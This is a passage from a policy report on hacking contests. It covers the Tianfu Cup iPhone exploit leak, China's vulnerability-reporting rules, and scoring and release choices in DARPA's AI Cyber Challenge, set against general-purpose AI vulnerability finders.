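Google's analysis is good evidence that Zhao and the attackers used the same flaw. The evidence that the attackers got it from the contest is weaker, because it depends largely on unnamed officials. Beer called the case a "three way collision" because Brandon Azad of Project Zero had independently found the flaw and reported it to Apple on December 6. The flaw had been in iPhones since 2014, and Beer described it as very simple to find, so the attackers could have found it themselves.

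However, Beer also noticed that the attackers' code and Zhao's demonstration shared a technique that Azad's lacked. Sources at Apple and in US intelligence told MIT Technology Review the two exploits were the same. Zhao denied any involvement and couldn't remember who had received the code after the contest. Zhao also suggested that the attacks probably came after the patch, but Google and Apple both documented attacks from before it. A leak from the contest is therefore the most likely explanation, but nobody has publicly proved it or shown who passed the code on.

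The contest probably improved the attackers' existing ability to hack iPhones. Beer estimates that the group had been hacking them for at least two years, and it already had another working method. Beer thinks the group switched because the new exploit was much more reliable and needed only one flaw instead of several. The contest added harm to the extent that this exploit let the group reach more phones. Nobody has measured how many more, but the hacked sites had thousands of visitors a week.

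### How Pwn2Own handles flaws

Pwn2Own, an international contest that the security company Trend Micro organizes, also pays people to break into widely used products, but the product's maker learns about the flaw almost at once. According to Briefly's *Blame a leak for Microsoft SharePoint attacks*, which excerpts a report by The Register, the contestant explains the method to the maker in a private room right after a successful demonstration. The organizers keep the details private. A Trend Micro researcher who took part in the disclosures in 2026, when the targets included AI software, wrote about the event without describing what the makers had learned.

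This arrangement reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. In May 2025 the researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa won $100,000 at Pwn2Own for breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Attackers began using the flaw on July 7, a day before Microsoft released its patch, and they could also get around the patch.

| | Tianfu Cup, 2018 | Pwn2Own, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
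| Product | iPhone | Microsoft SharePoint |
| Prize | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Time from contest to first patch | 66 days | 53 days |
| Attacks before the patch | Yes | Yes |
| Suspected source | The contest entry | Microsoft's early warnings to security firms |

Microsoft gives some security firms details of flaws two weeks before it releases patches, so the firms can prepare protections for their customers. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro suspects that someone leaked the SharePoint flaw from this program, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Microsoft investigated whether this happened after seeing two Chinese state-linked groups and a third group based in China use the flaw. The timing fits a leak, but the attackers might have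 found the flaw independently.

If Childs is right, the contest's handling of the flaw was not to blame. A flaw reported through an ordinary bug bounty could have leaked from the same program.

### Why Chinese researchers stopped competing abroad

*From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) reports that one Chinese team won 13% of the prize money at Pwn2Own in 2014, and that several Chinese teams together won nearly 80% in 2017. Zhou Hongyi, the head of Qihoo 360, then argued that researchers and their knowledge should stay in China, because flaws that become public can "no longer be used". By 2018 the Chinese government had barred researchers from such contests abroad, and the Tianfu Cup began that November.

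The new policy, set out in a 2018 Chinese government notice, required hackers to apply to the Ministry of Public Security before traveling to contests abroad, according to *Capture the (red) flag*, a study by Cary and Benincasa (2024) for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Flaws found at contests in China had to be reported to "public security and other relevant departments". The notice also banned using large prizes to attract contestants, but the Tianfu Cup ignored that ban.

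Since September 2021, organizations that do business in China have had to report zero-days to the government within 48 hours. If this rule had covered Chaos, and Apple had taken as long to fix the flaw as it did, the government would have had about 64 days to use it before the patch. The rule gives the government a regular supply of flaws to choose from, though it doesn't make using them legal or certain.

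Its effect on individuals is less clear. According to Cary and Benincasa, a strict reading means a researcher should tell only the product's maker about a vulnerability until a patch is public, but some researchers report to the government anyway out of fear.

They have some reason to be afraid. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, an extremely serious flaw in a logging tool that millions of people use, and reported it directly to the tool's maintainers. This was normal coordinated disclosure, and it gave the maintainers a few weeks to prepare a patch. Benincasa writes that the government fined Alibaba and suspended an information-sharing arrangement with it because the company hadn't told the authorities.

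Companies also voluntarily send flaws to a database overseen by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Twenty-nine companies, including Qihoo 360, are in the group with the highest yearly quota of flaws, which they must meet to keep their status. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry was assessing the flaws it received for use in intelligence operations.

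Some evidence suggests that contest entries also reach attackers. Uren (2024), in *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*, reports that employees of i-SOON, a company that hacks for the Chinese government, believed that security agencies passed exploits from the Tianfu Cup to contractors for use. The employees were in a good position to know, but their belief doesn't prove that any particular exploit was passed on.

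Contestants at the Tianfu Cup demonstrated 30 exploits against important US software in 2021, 40% more than at Pwn2Own that year. In 2023 the contest shifted toward Chinese products. It was not held for the next two years, then returned in January 2026 under the Ministry of Public Security with even more secrecy, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*. The ministry is also among the agencies entitled to receive the flaws contestants find. Outsiders can't easily check what those flaws are or when the products' makers learned of them.

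AI could increase the number of flaws that reach the government this way. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that 360 Digital Security Group says its AI has found 1,000 vulnerabilities, including some at the Tianfu Cup. But most vulnerability research happens outside contests, and the reporting rule covers that too. Closing the Tianfu Cup would remove an incentive to look for flaws without ending the government's access to them.

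### China copies DARPA's first contest

The artificial flaws in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge were useless to attackers, but the event made a strong impression in China. Cary traces much of the response to Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank and lead author of a national plan for AI. Xu compared Mayhem's brief lead over some human teams at DEF CON with the AI program AlphaGo's victory over one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and argued in 2017 that China must speed up its work on machines for repair, attack and defense.

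Later that year, 22 teams entered the first of China's Robot Hacking Games, in Wuhan. As in DARPA's contest, their systems had to find, patch and exploit flaws automatically. The teams also decorated their server racks with similar lights and colors. The winner was the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military academy, which beat a team that had reached DARPA's final.

By 2021, China had held at least seven of these competitions, or at least a dozen events if one includes preliminary rounds. The military's role grew:

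- A bureau of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Education managed the first three.
- In 2019, a university belonging to the part of the military responsible for hacking operations helped oversee one for college students.
- In 2021, a laboratory under the military's weapons development department ran another. It included a contest in which an automated system worked alongside two people.

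DARPA probably made this work happen sooner, but China might well have pursued it anyway. AlphaGo had also impressed Xu, as had WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017 and locked people's files for ransom. In 2014, two years before DARPA's final, Chinese leaders had set the goal of making China a "cyber powerhouse". Prizes in the Chinese competitions were only about $50,000, and Cary argues that political pressure to take part mattered more than the money. DARPA mainly contributed a model for organizing the research and evidence that it could succeed.

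It is harder to show that the competitions improved China's attacks. Cary expected state hackers to adopt the tools, but partly inferred this from what had happened to Chaos. In 2021, nobody had yet built a system that could handle every step. The competitions also tested automatic repair, which could help Chinese defenders.

The most suggestive link between the competitions and attackers is Integrity Tech, the company that hosted the competitions and owns their format. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized a network of hijacked devices that Integrity Tech ran, and linked it to a Chinese state-linked group that attacked infrastructure in the United States and Taiwan. The network contained more than 260,000 devices in June 2024, according to Cary and Benincasa. The case shows that a contest organizer can also take part in attacks, but not that Integrity Tech used anything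 from the contests to do so.

Similarity alone is weak evidence that one contest influenced another. In August 2026, Hong Kong held the final of its first "AI Cybersecurity Challenge", in which 40 teams sent AI agents into a simulated network to find flaws. Yangtse Evening Post's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026) reports that 290 teams entered but doesn't mention any connection with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. By then, what AI models could do was obvious enough that a sponsor didn't need DARPA's example.

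### Copied code and a would-be buyer

One person familiar with the first Robot Hacking Games told Cary that a Chinese team had copied code published by a participant in DARPA's contest. The team lost. This account has a single anonymous source. If it is accurate, the published code let the team enter without building its own system, but didn't make it competitive with teams that had built theirs.

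Buying technology from a winning team could be more useful than getting the code alone, because the buyer might also get help from the people who understand it. Cary cites a 2017 CyberScoop report that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners of DARPA's contest. The attempt shows that a technology can attract foreign buyers even when its owner keeps the code private, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

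### Who learns from hacking contests?

In a typical hacking contest, contestants break into practice systems that the organizers have prepared. Most contests don't require them to find new flaws, so they mainly gain experience. Cary and Benincasa identified 129 such competitions and related events in China since 2004, of which 54 recurred annually. The largest, the Wangding Cup, has attracted more than 35,000 participants in a year. Participant totals count the same person again each year, so they overstate the number of people trained.

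Several of these contests help the government find recruits. The Ministry of Public Security uses the Wangding Cup to choose people for a national talent program. Another contest adds its semifinalists to a national database of security talent, but it isn't clear who uses the database or whether it works.

Cary and Benincasa suspect that students in one contest, the Zhujian Cup in December 2023, went further and attacked a real intelligence target, but acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof. Before the contest, students had to pass a political background check, promise secrecy and agree to delete any data they obtained and any back doors they installed. Those promises make little sense for a practice system, which contains nothing worth stealing.

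Recruitment of this kind also happens in the United States, which holds many hacking contests and where the National Security Agency helps certify university programs in cyber operations. Hacking skills help defenders too, and one Chinese contest is for staff who protect hospital networks. Nobody has published how many contestants later worked in attack and how many in defense, so although the study is good evidence that Chinese security agencies use contests to find talent, it can't show how much those contests strengthened their attacks.

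A few exceptional people may matter more than thousands of beginners. Benincasa examined flaws that researchers reported to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android program between 2017 and 2023. Chinese researchers reported 27% of them, and a handful of those researchers accounted for much of that share.

The clearest example is Yuki Chen, who led a Qihoo 360 team to success at Pwn2Own from 2015 to 2017. By 2020 that team was Microsoft's largest Chinese contributor, and Chen accounted for nearly 70% of its reports. After Chen left to co-found Cyber Kunlun, Qihoo 360's reports to Microsoft dropped sharply, and Cyber Kunlun supplied over 40% of all Chinese reports to Microsoft from 2021 to 2023. Chen made more than 60% of Cyber Kunlun's reports, or about a quarter of the Chinese total.

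These researchers mostly help defenders directly, because Microsoft, Apple and Google can fix the flaws they report. If Western companies excluded them to prevent leaks, the companies would lose more than a quarter of their outside reports on these products, while the Chinese government could still collect the flaws. The researchers don't necessarily want to help with attacks. Qidan He, who became famous at Pwn2Own, lost a job at the Chinese retailer Pinduoduo after refusing to hack for the company. But the reporting rules let the government use researchers' discoveries even if they refuse to help with an attack.

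Because so few people do so much of the work, the number of contestants is a poor measure of leakage. A contest that reveals one person as talented as Yuki Chen could matter more to an intelligence agency than another 10,000 participants in the Wangding Cup. But someone that talented might have attracted attention without a contest.

### Did the AI Cyber Challenge arm attackers?

DARPA required the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge to publish their systems. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists the release of code and data among the contest's basic features. Anyone can therefore download software that searches real programs for flaws and proves they exist, and a criminal can leave out the part that writes patches.

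The obstacles that kept defenders from using these systems, such as the need to get permission and review patches, may not stop attackers. A system that works on only a few programs may also be good enough for an attacker.

The systems' cost would stop a volunteer maintainer or a small-time criminal from using them, but a well-funded attacker such as an intelligence agency could afford the cloud computing and hire engineers to adapt the code. The cheaper OSS-CRS framework helps volunteers catch up, but small-time criminals can use it too.

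One reply to these worries is that attackers already have comparable AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese models that anyone can download are approaching the best US models at finding and exploiting flaws. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai planned to delay the release of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because it considered the model so capable at this. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes a case that Google confirmed in May 2026. A criminal had used an AI model to find a way around two-factor authentication, the extra check many websites make after a password, and exploited it before any defender knew about it.

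That criminal didn't need a contest system. Ordinary fuzzing also succeeded in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that the contest systems added only part of what an attacker could do. But the argument that attackers can do without these systems is stronger for 2026 than for August 2025, when the first teams published their code and AI models were less capable. The argument also weakens the case for the contest's benefits, because if a current model makes the released systems unnecessary for attackers, it makes them less necessary for defenders too.

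Another reply is that defenders can run the same systems first and fix what they find, as several teams have already done. Defenders also have some advantages. An attacker still has to turn a crashing input into an exploit, and the original systems work best on OSS-Fuzz projects, whose maintainers are more likely to be prepared for reports.

Finding flaws first helps defenders only if someone fixes them before attackers exploit them. Of the flaws the FuzzingBrain team had found by February 2026, 26 had no recorded fix. An attacker who ran the same system on the same projects could have found some of them. Attackers could also run it on neglected projects that none of the teams had searched. DARPA gave defenders no head start with the published code, since everyone could download it at the same time.

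The release probably helped defenders more than attackers where maintainers respond quickly, but it may have helped attackers more where nobody does. Better AI models have probably reduced its effect on both sides since then.

Whether attackers have used any of the released systems is unknown, and a lack of reports wouldn't show that they haven't. A flaw found with Atlantis, the winning system, looks the same as one found by reading the code. Investigators might find a copy of the software on a server seized from a criminal group, but they would probably miss an intelligence agency that ran it privately and used only the results.

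The Chaos case shows how long such evidence can take to appear. Google found the hacked websites by chance, and its public account of the attacks still came nine months after the Tianfu Cup. The US government's conclusion became public almost two years after that. The first AI Cyber Challenge teams published their systems only 16 months ago, so a lack of reported misuse so far would be weak evidence that attackers have ignored them. If investigators caught an attacker using one of these systems to find a flaw, they would still have to ask whether a current AI model could have found it without that system.

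## Which contest rules favor defenders?

The organizer of a contest decides what earns points, which programs the teams work on and what happens to the results. Each decision can move money and effort toward attack or defense, and the scoring can also change who wins.

### What earns points

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, teams earned points mainly for proofs of vulnerability, patches and bundles. This is how they would have ranked on proofs or patches alone:

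| Team | Proofs only | Patches only | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 (1st) | 171.0 (1st) | 1st |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 (2nd) | 14.2 (6th) | 6th |
| Theori | 54.3 (3rd) | 101.6 (2nd) | 3rd |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 (4th) | 100.9 (3rd) | 2nd |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 (5th) | 68.8 (4th) | 4th |
| Shellphish | 47.8 (6th) | 54.3 (5th) | 5th |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 (7th) | 4.9 (7th) | 7th |

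Kim and colleagues report that 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 flaws, two fewer than the contest's winner. If the contest had scored only proofs of flaws, 42-b3yond-6ug would have won the $3 million second prize, and Trail of Bits, which won it, would have finished outside the top three.

Because of a bug in its submission software, 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points, so its low patch score doesn't mean it was bad at repair. If its ratio of patch points to proof points had matched Trail of Bits', it would have had about 135 patch points and finished second. With Shellphish's lower ratio, it would have finished fourth.

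Different rules would also have changed how teams competed. Team Atlanta set aside about a quarter of its language-model budget for patching, money it could have spent on finding more flaws if patches had earned nothing. A contest that paid only for proofs that flaws exist would therefore have funded more of the research that attackers can use.

Detailed rules also have a drawback. DARPA lowered a team's accuracy score for submitting two patches for the same flaw. The penalty suits maintainers, who don't want to review the same repair twice, but lkmidas (2025) says in *Two-year Recap* that it created "gamesmanship". lkmidas, a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, says the team built two extra components to avoid the penalty. They tested each patch against the crashing inputs for other flaws. If two patches each stopped the other's crash, the system submitted only one.

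The team finished these components very close to the deadline because DARPA announced its final decisions on duplicates only around the last practice round. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) dates the revised rules to June 6, 20 days before the scored round. lkmidas doesn't link the late change to the bug that lost the team its patch points, but a rushed component is more likely to have bugs. An organizer could easily avoid this rush by finalizing the rules before the last practice round.

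### How to check a patch

A patch that hides a crash is often easier to write than one that fixes the underlying bug, so teams have little reason to write a real fix if passing automatic tests is enough to earn points.

*PatchBench* (2026) measured how much the choice of checks affects the scores of 11 repair systems, including the top three from the AI Cyber Challenge. When the only test was whether the original input still caused a crash, the systems appeared to solve 1.83 times as many tasks as under fuller checks. The best three systems stopped over 97% of the original crashes but properly solved only about half the tasks.

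Better models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In Team Atlanta's February 2026 test, the best combination of agent and model correctly repaired about 71% of the contest's flaws, compared with 52% for Claude Code in 2025. But across all ten combinations, reviewers found 145 patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong. Of these, 55 changed the program's normal behavior, 38 treated the symptom instead of the cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak.

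Expert review can catch all of these mistakes, but it takes a lot of work. Team Atlanta read 630 patches, had a second person check 456 of them, and still couldn't agree on a few. Contestants could try to game the review by writing persuasive explanations for weak patches, or by submitting so many patches that the reviewers have to hurry.

An organizer could save money by reviewing a random sample, but the penalty for a wrong patch would have to be large. Suppose a patch that passes the automatic tests earns 6 points and experts review one in five. A team that submits a patch it knows to be wrong keeps the points 80% of the time, for an average gain of 4.8 points, so the penalty has to exceed 24 points to make this unprofitable. A penalty that large would also discourage honest teams from submitting patches they were unsure about.

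**Hidden tests** take little effort to run once written, and they apply equally to every team. DARPA's guide allowed the organizers to add their own tests of whether a patched program still worked, and warned that the competing systems might have no way to run them. In the earlier example of the image program, a lazy patch might stop the attack by rejecting every file with more than 200 colors. A hidden test with a harmless 256-color picture would show that the patch also blocks legitimate files.

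Such tests catch only the mistakes the organizer thought of. Teams can also learn what the tests check by submitting slightly different patches and seeing which ones fail, much as entrants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge fitted their models to the public videos. Limiting the number of submissions and withholding results until the contest ends would prevent most of this probing.

**A maintainer's acceptance** is closer to what defenders need. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program in which the company's engineers give open-source projects patches as well as bug reports. By June 2026, over 30 projects had joined and maintainers had accepted 37 contributions, some of which added tests or other improvements. This is good evidence that maintainers welcome such work from professionals, but weaker evidence about what would happen if strangers earned money for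 every accepted patch.

Those strangers could look for trivial bugs, split one repair into several patches, or pester tired volunteers into accepting their patches. A dishonest maintainer could plant flaws and share the reward for fixing them. A sponsor could limit these tricks by choosing the projects itself, paying per flaw fixed rather than per patch, and withholding the money for a few months in case the maintainer removes the patch.

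Teams should also pay maintainers for each review, whether or not the maintainer accepts the patch. Suppose an accepted patch earns a team $1,000 and each review costs it $200. If maintainers accept half of its patches, the team nets $600 per accepted patch. At 20% it breaks even, and at 10% it loses $1,000 per accepted patch. Collecting these fees from seven finalists would be much easier than charging everyone who reports a bug, an idea that curl rejected.

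These methods work best together. Hidden tests can remove most bad patches with little effort, experts can review the rest, and the last part of the prize can depend on whether maintainers accept the patches.

### Which programs to use as targets

Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* explains that real software is much harder to handle than the self-contained programs in DARPA's 2016 contest. According to lkmidas, who worked on the Linux kernel for the semifinal, the AI Cyber Challenge's organizers at first hoped to include many programming languages, but they narrowed the final to C and Java and dropped the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Realistic targets therefore make a contest's results more useful, but only for the kinds of software the organizers can include.

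Planting new flaws in copies of real software, as DARPA did, is a good compromise, even though repairing those flaws protects nobody. Old, published flaws would be easier to prepare, but *PatchBench* found that AI models' memory of past fixes is a critical problem for tests that use them.

An organizer can also choose flaws that shift the work toward repair. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organizers wrote in their notes that the tasks for Wireshark, the network tool shadowsocks and the Linux component systemd were meant to test patching and recognizing duplicates. Ordinary fuzzing could find most of the flaws in these tasks.

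A sponsor could go further and give every team the crashing inputs, then pay only for repairs. This would remove the reward for better discovery tools, which attackers could also use. This design makes more sense now than in 2023, because AI already finds more flaws than many maintainers can fix. But the teams wouldn't find any real flaws, and they would have less reason to build systems that handle the whole process from discovery to repair.

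Such a contest should include some inaccurate bug reports, because real ones often contain mistakes. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that in a study by the password-manager company 1Password, AI tools fixed flaws 65% of the time when they had good guidance but only 15.2% of the time when the guidance was wrong. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* acknowledges criticism that the study's cost limits and default settings may have worsened the tools' results. The large difference is still a good reason to test whether a repair system can detect a bad report.

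### Who may enter

Restricting entry to vetted people makes sense when the contest creates dangerous knowledge, as OpenAI's biology bounties do. It helps much less when winners must publish their software, since attackers can get the code without entering.

Competing takes a lot of work, even when anyone can enter. About 15 members of 42-b3yond-6ug worked full-time on the final, and lkmidas writes that the team largely set aside coursework and research projects. DARPA lowered this barrier with a separate track for small businesses, choosing seven winners from written proposals in March 2024. One was 42-b3yond-6ug, a group of students and professors from five universities, which later found almost as many flaws as the contest's winner. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the team might have entered without the separate track.

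The organizer should run simple baseline systems alongside the teams' own, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, so that researchers can see where the teams improved on existing tools. A sponsor could also pay extra for repairs that the baseline could not make, which would reward work that is more likely to be new. If a free coding agent repaired 33 flaws and the best team repaired 40, for example, the results would be clear evidence of progress on only seven.

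### Who learns of real flaws first

The Tianfu Cup is the best argument for telling a product's maker about a flaw at once, since attackers used the winning iPhone flaw before Apple fixed it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, specialists checked the real flaws before contacting maintainers privately. The details stay secret until the maintainers release a fix or a standard 90-day period ends, according to Zhang and colleagues.

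But the private reports may have come too late. The scored round ended in early July 2025, and Zhang and colleagues write that reporting began shortly after the final in August. Four teams had published their systems on the day DARPA announced the results. Attackers may therefore have been able to download these systems, which had found real flaws, before the affected maintainers knew about those flaws. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

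To prevent this, an organizer could hire people before the round starts, then have them check the flaws and report each real one as soon as they confirm it. The main drawback is that some of them may have little to do if the systems find few real flaws.

### What to publish and when

Teams could publish their code after the 90-day period instead of on the day of the awards. Defenders would also have to wait, but in the AI Cyber Challenge they would have lost little, because the published systems were so hard to run.

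Some of the most useful records a contest can publish are of little help to attackers. Zhang and colleagues couldn't always tell why a system had missed a flaw, because the organizers had designed the logs for monitoring and scoring, and teams chose which data to upload. The researchers recommend recording each system's decisions and intermediate results. These records would let other defenders learn from failures, though teams would have to reveal more about their methods.

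Publishing the planted flaws gives researchers a common test, but future AI models may memorize the answers. An organizer could keep some tasks private for later comparisons.

### What to pay for after the final

Two of the six objectives that DARPA's guide lists for the final are getting open-source projects to adopt the tools and producing software ready for real-world use, but the score measured neither. The later prize for work on real software was small.

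A sponsor could hold back part of each prize, for example by paying the winner $3 million at the awards and another $1 million after maintainers outside the team have used the system for a year. The team would then have a reason to make the system cheap and easy to install. This can take a lot of work, as shown by Mayhem, which was slow to go from contest entry to military product.

Holding money back has drawbacks because university teams may break up when students graduate, and an AI system can become obsolete within a year. The sponsor should let a team earn the final payment by moving its system's best parts into another tool, since the goal is to benefit defenders.

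### Rules that deserve a trial

Zhang and colleagues recommend several changes that could make a future contest more useful to defenders, including letting systems attack each other's patches. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams submitted inputs that would crash a program only for the original programs. A system that could study a rival's patched code might find a way around a weak check.

If rivals earned points only for attacks, the contest would miss the most common mistake in Team Atlanta's test, which was a patch that changed what the program normally does. Rivals should therefore also earn points for submitting a harmless input that the original program handled correctly and the patched one does not. In the image example, this could be an ordinary picture that no longer opens. But this contest would also train systems to get around new patches, as attackers do. Friendly teams might also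 agree not to test each other's patches, though the organizer could make this less likely by hiding who wrote each patch.

Another recommendation is a **low-budget track** for tools that individual developers and small teams could afford. The final's results show how much this might change the ranking. Trail of Bits calculated what each team spent on computing and language models for every point:

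| Team | Cost per point |
|---|---|
| Theori | $151 |
| Trail of Bits | $181 |
| Team Atlanta | $263 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $379 |
| Shellphish | $425 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $490 |
| Lacrosse | $751 |

Theori, which came third, would have won if teams had been ranked by cost per point. But a contest shouldn't rank teams by that alone, because a system could do well by fixing one easy flaw and then stopping. A fixed limit, such as one ordinary computer and $50 of language-model use per project, would be better. Teams could still spend heavily before the contest. Five finalists, for instance, prepared collections of test inputs. The organizer would therefore have to limit preparation too, or require teams to publish what they prepared.

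An **open-model track** would require systems to use models that anyone can download. Volunteers could run these on their own computers without paying a model company for each request or sending it details of an unfixed flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge gave teams little reason to use such models. About 94% of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams adapted open models, and only one used its model in the final.

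Team Atlanta trained its model to find the code needed to write a patch. The need for this became clear when an ordinary agent tried to repair a planted flaw in the web server nginx. Team Atlanta reports that only 5 of the agent's 20 patches compiled, but 18 of 20 did once it had two missing definitions. A track limited to such repair models would favor defenders more than one that also rewarded finding flaws, because attackers could use an open flaw-finding model with no company monitoring for misuse.

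Organizers could also **find a buyer before the contest begins**. A group of hospitals might promise to use any system that meets certain standards, and the sponsor would pay $20,000 for each of the first 50 hospitals that run it for a year. The hospitals would help choose the tasks, so they would probably ask for systems that work on medical devices without source code, which the AI Cyber Challenge did not require. The $1 million total is modest for a large contest, but the hospitals need a way to withdraw from the promise if a better tool appears before the contest ends.

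Finally, teams could **release their systems in stages**. Tools for checking and repairing flaws would come out first, tools for finding flaws later, and tools for exploiting them last or not at all. The AI Cyber Challenge's systems only had to crash a program, but some included agents that craft an input to trigger a suspected flaw. Organizers could give maintainers these agents before releasing them to everyone.

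Staged release would work only if teams built the parts to run separately. It also loses value as publicly available AI models improve, because attackers can use those instead. A delay of a few months might still help maintainers if the sponsor pays them to run the tools during that time.

### Comparing the choices

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

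| Choice | Expected effect | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points for repair than for discovery | Moves effort from finding flaws to fixing them | Moderate: economic theory and one large contest | Complicated rules that teams try to game |
| Hidden tests and expert review | Fewer wrong patches | Strong: several studies found many wrong patches that passed automatic tests | Weeks of expert work |
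| Payment when maintainers accept a patch | Patches that people actually use | Weak: maintainers accept some AI-assisted work, but payment is largely untested | Slow results and more work for maintainers |
| Planted flaws in real software | Realistic practice that gives attackers no usable flaws | Moderate: DARPA did this successfully | Repairing the flaws protects nobody |
| Crashing inputs supplied, payment only for repair | Less research that attackers can use | Weak: no large trial | Teams find no real flaws |
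| Early funding for small teams | A wider range of entrants | Weak: one good example | Some funded teams will fail |
| A baseline system run by the organizer | Shows what the teams have added | Moderate: laboratory comparisons were informative | A small amount of engineering |
| Immediate private reports of real flaws | Fewer attacks before a patch | Moderate: the Tianfu Cup case | Specialists on call to check the flaws |
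| Code published only after the reporting period | Less chance for attackers to find the same flaws first | Weak: no known misuse to compare | Defenders also wait |
| Part of the prize held back until people use the tool | Systems that outsiders can run | Moderate: Mayhem's history and a few federal contests | Winners wait for their money |
| Attacks on rivals' patches | Exposes incomplete repairs | Weak: tried only in a different form in 2016 | Better methods for getting around patches |
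| Low-budget track | Tools that volunteers can afford | Moderate: a cheap conversion of Atlantis found real bugs | Also helps attackers with little money |
| Open-model track for repair | Repair tools that anyone can run | Weak: one finalist used such a model | Probably weaker performance at first |
| A buyer committed in advance | Faster use by defenders | Moderate: vaccine purchases and encryption standards | The buyer may get an outdated tool |
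| Release in stages | A head start for maintainers | Weak: no large trial | Extra engineering and a shrinking benefit as AI improves |

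## When do grants, purchases or early access to models work better?

Two Anthropic models have found many serious software flaws without anyone offering a prize for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, in February 2026, six months after DARPA announced the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge. The model had already found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). It had ordinary tools such as fuzzers but no custom software to guide its search (SC Media, 2026). Mythos Preview followed in April. By then it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic.

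### What did the AI Cyber Challenge add?

The contest's finalists say their systems could already do this kind of work before Mythos appeared. When it did, Tyler Nighswander of the third-placed team, Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". The finalists also point out that their systems test their own patches and are cheaper to run, and that anyone can download the code.

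The contest gave its teams a head start of about six months in finding flaws, from its final results to the release of Opus 4.6. The teams found 83 flaws for DARPA's second prize, over a period that fell mostly before that release. But a general-purpose model would probably have found many of the same flaws later in 2026.

Model progress is the main reason to doubt that the contest added much more. The best results on CyberGym, an academic test of how well AI finds vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The contest can explain little of that rise, because it didn't pay anyone to train a leading model. The finalists instead depended on AI companies' models, and nearly all of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

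The case for the contest is stronger for repairing flaws than for finding them. Its rules made teams test patches automatically, and it left a public record of seven complete systems and hundreds of patches. Researchers have since used this record to measure how often AI repairs are wrong. A company selling a model has less reason to publish the model's failures in such detail. Overall, the contest probably brought automated flaw-finding forward by months rather than years, and added more to knowledge of how to repair flaws.

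### Are the contest's tools cheaper?

Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company using Claude to search a large program for flaws might spend $50,000 to $75,000 without realizing it. He was warning about careless use, not reporting a measured cost per flaw. The original contest systems could be expensive too, and nobody has published the cost of running Mythos and a contest system on the same programs.

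The software that organizes a model's work affects the cost. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Agents that shared information found 266 using 27 million tokens, about a third as many per vulnerability. Contest teams also did this kind of engineering, but Anthropic had its own reasons to do it.

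The share of flaws that maintainers have fixed can be roughly compared. Maintainers had fixed 58% of the 62 flaws found by the contest team FuzzingBrain by February 2026, and 12% of the 5,087 reported by Anthropic by November. This doesn't mean the flaws FuzzingBrain found were more important. The team had found about 2.4 flaws per project, while Anthropic had reported about 7.5, and maintainers can deal with a few reports more easily than a long list. Many of Anthropic's reports were also recent.

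### Early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. The partners mostly searched their own software for vulnerabilities, so the people who received the findings could also fix the code.

In the first month or so, the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's result is more informative because it includes repairs.

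In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding details. Outside tests support Anthropic on the first point. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks, and the security-testing company XBOW called its source-code analysis exceptional. Schneier's complaint about patches was fair for open-source software, but less so for partners such as Mozilla. The lack of detail makes Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access especially useful.

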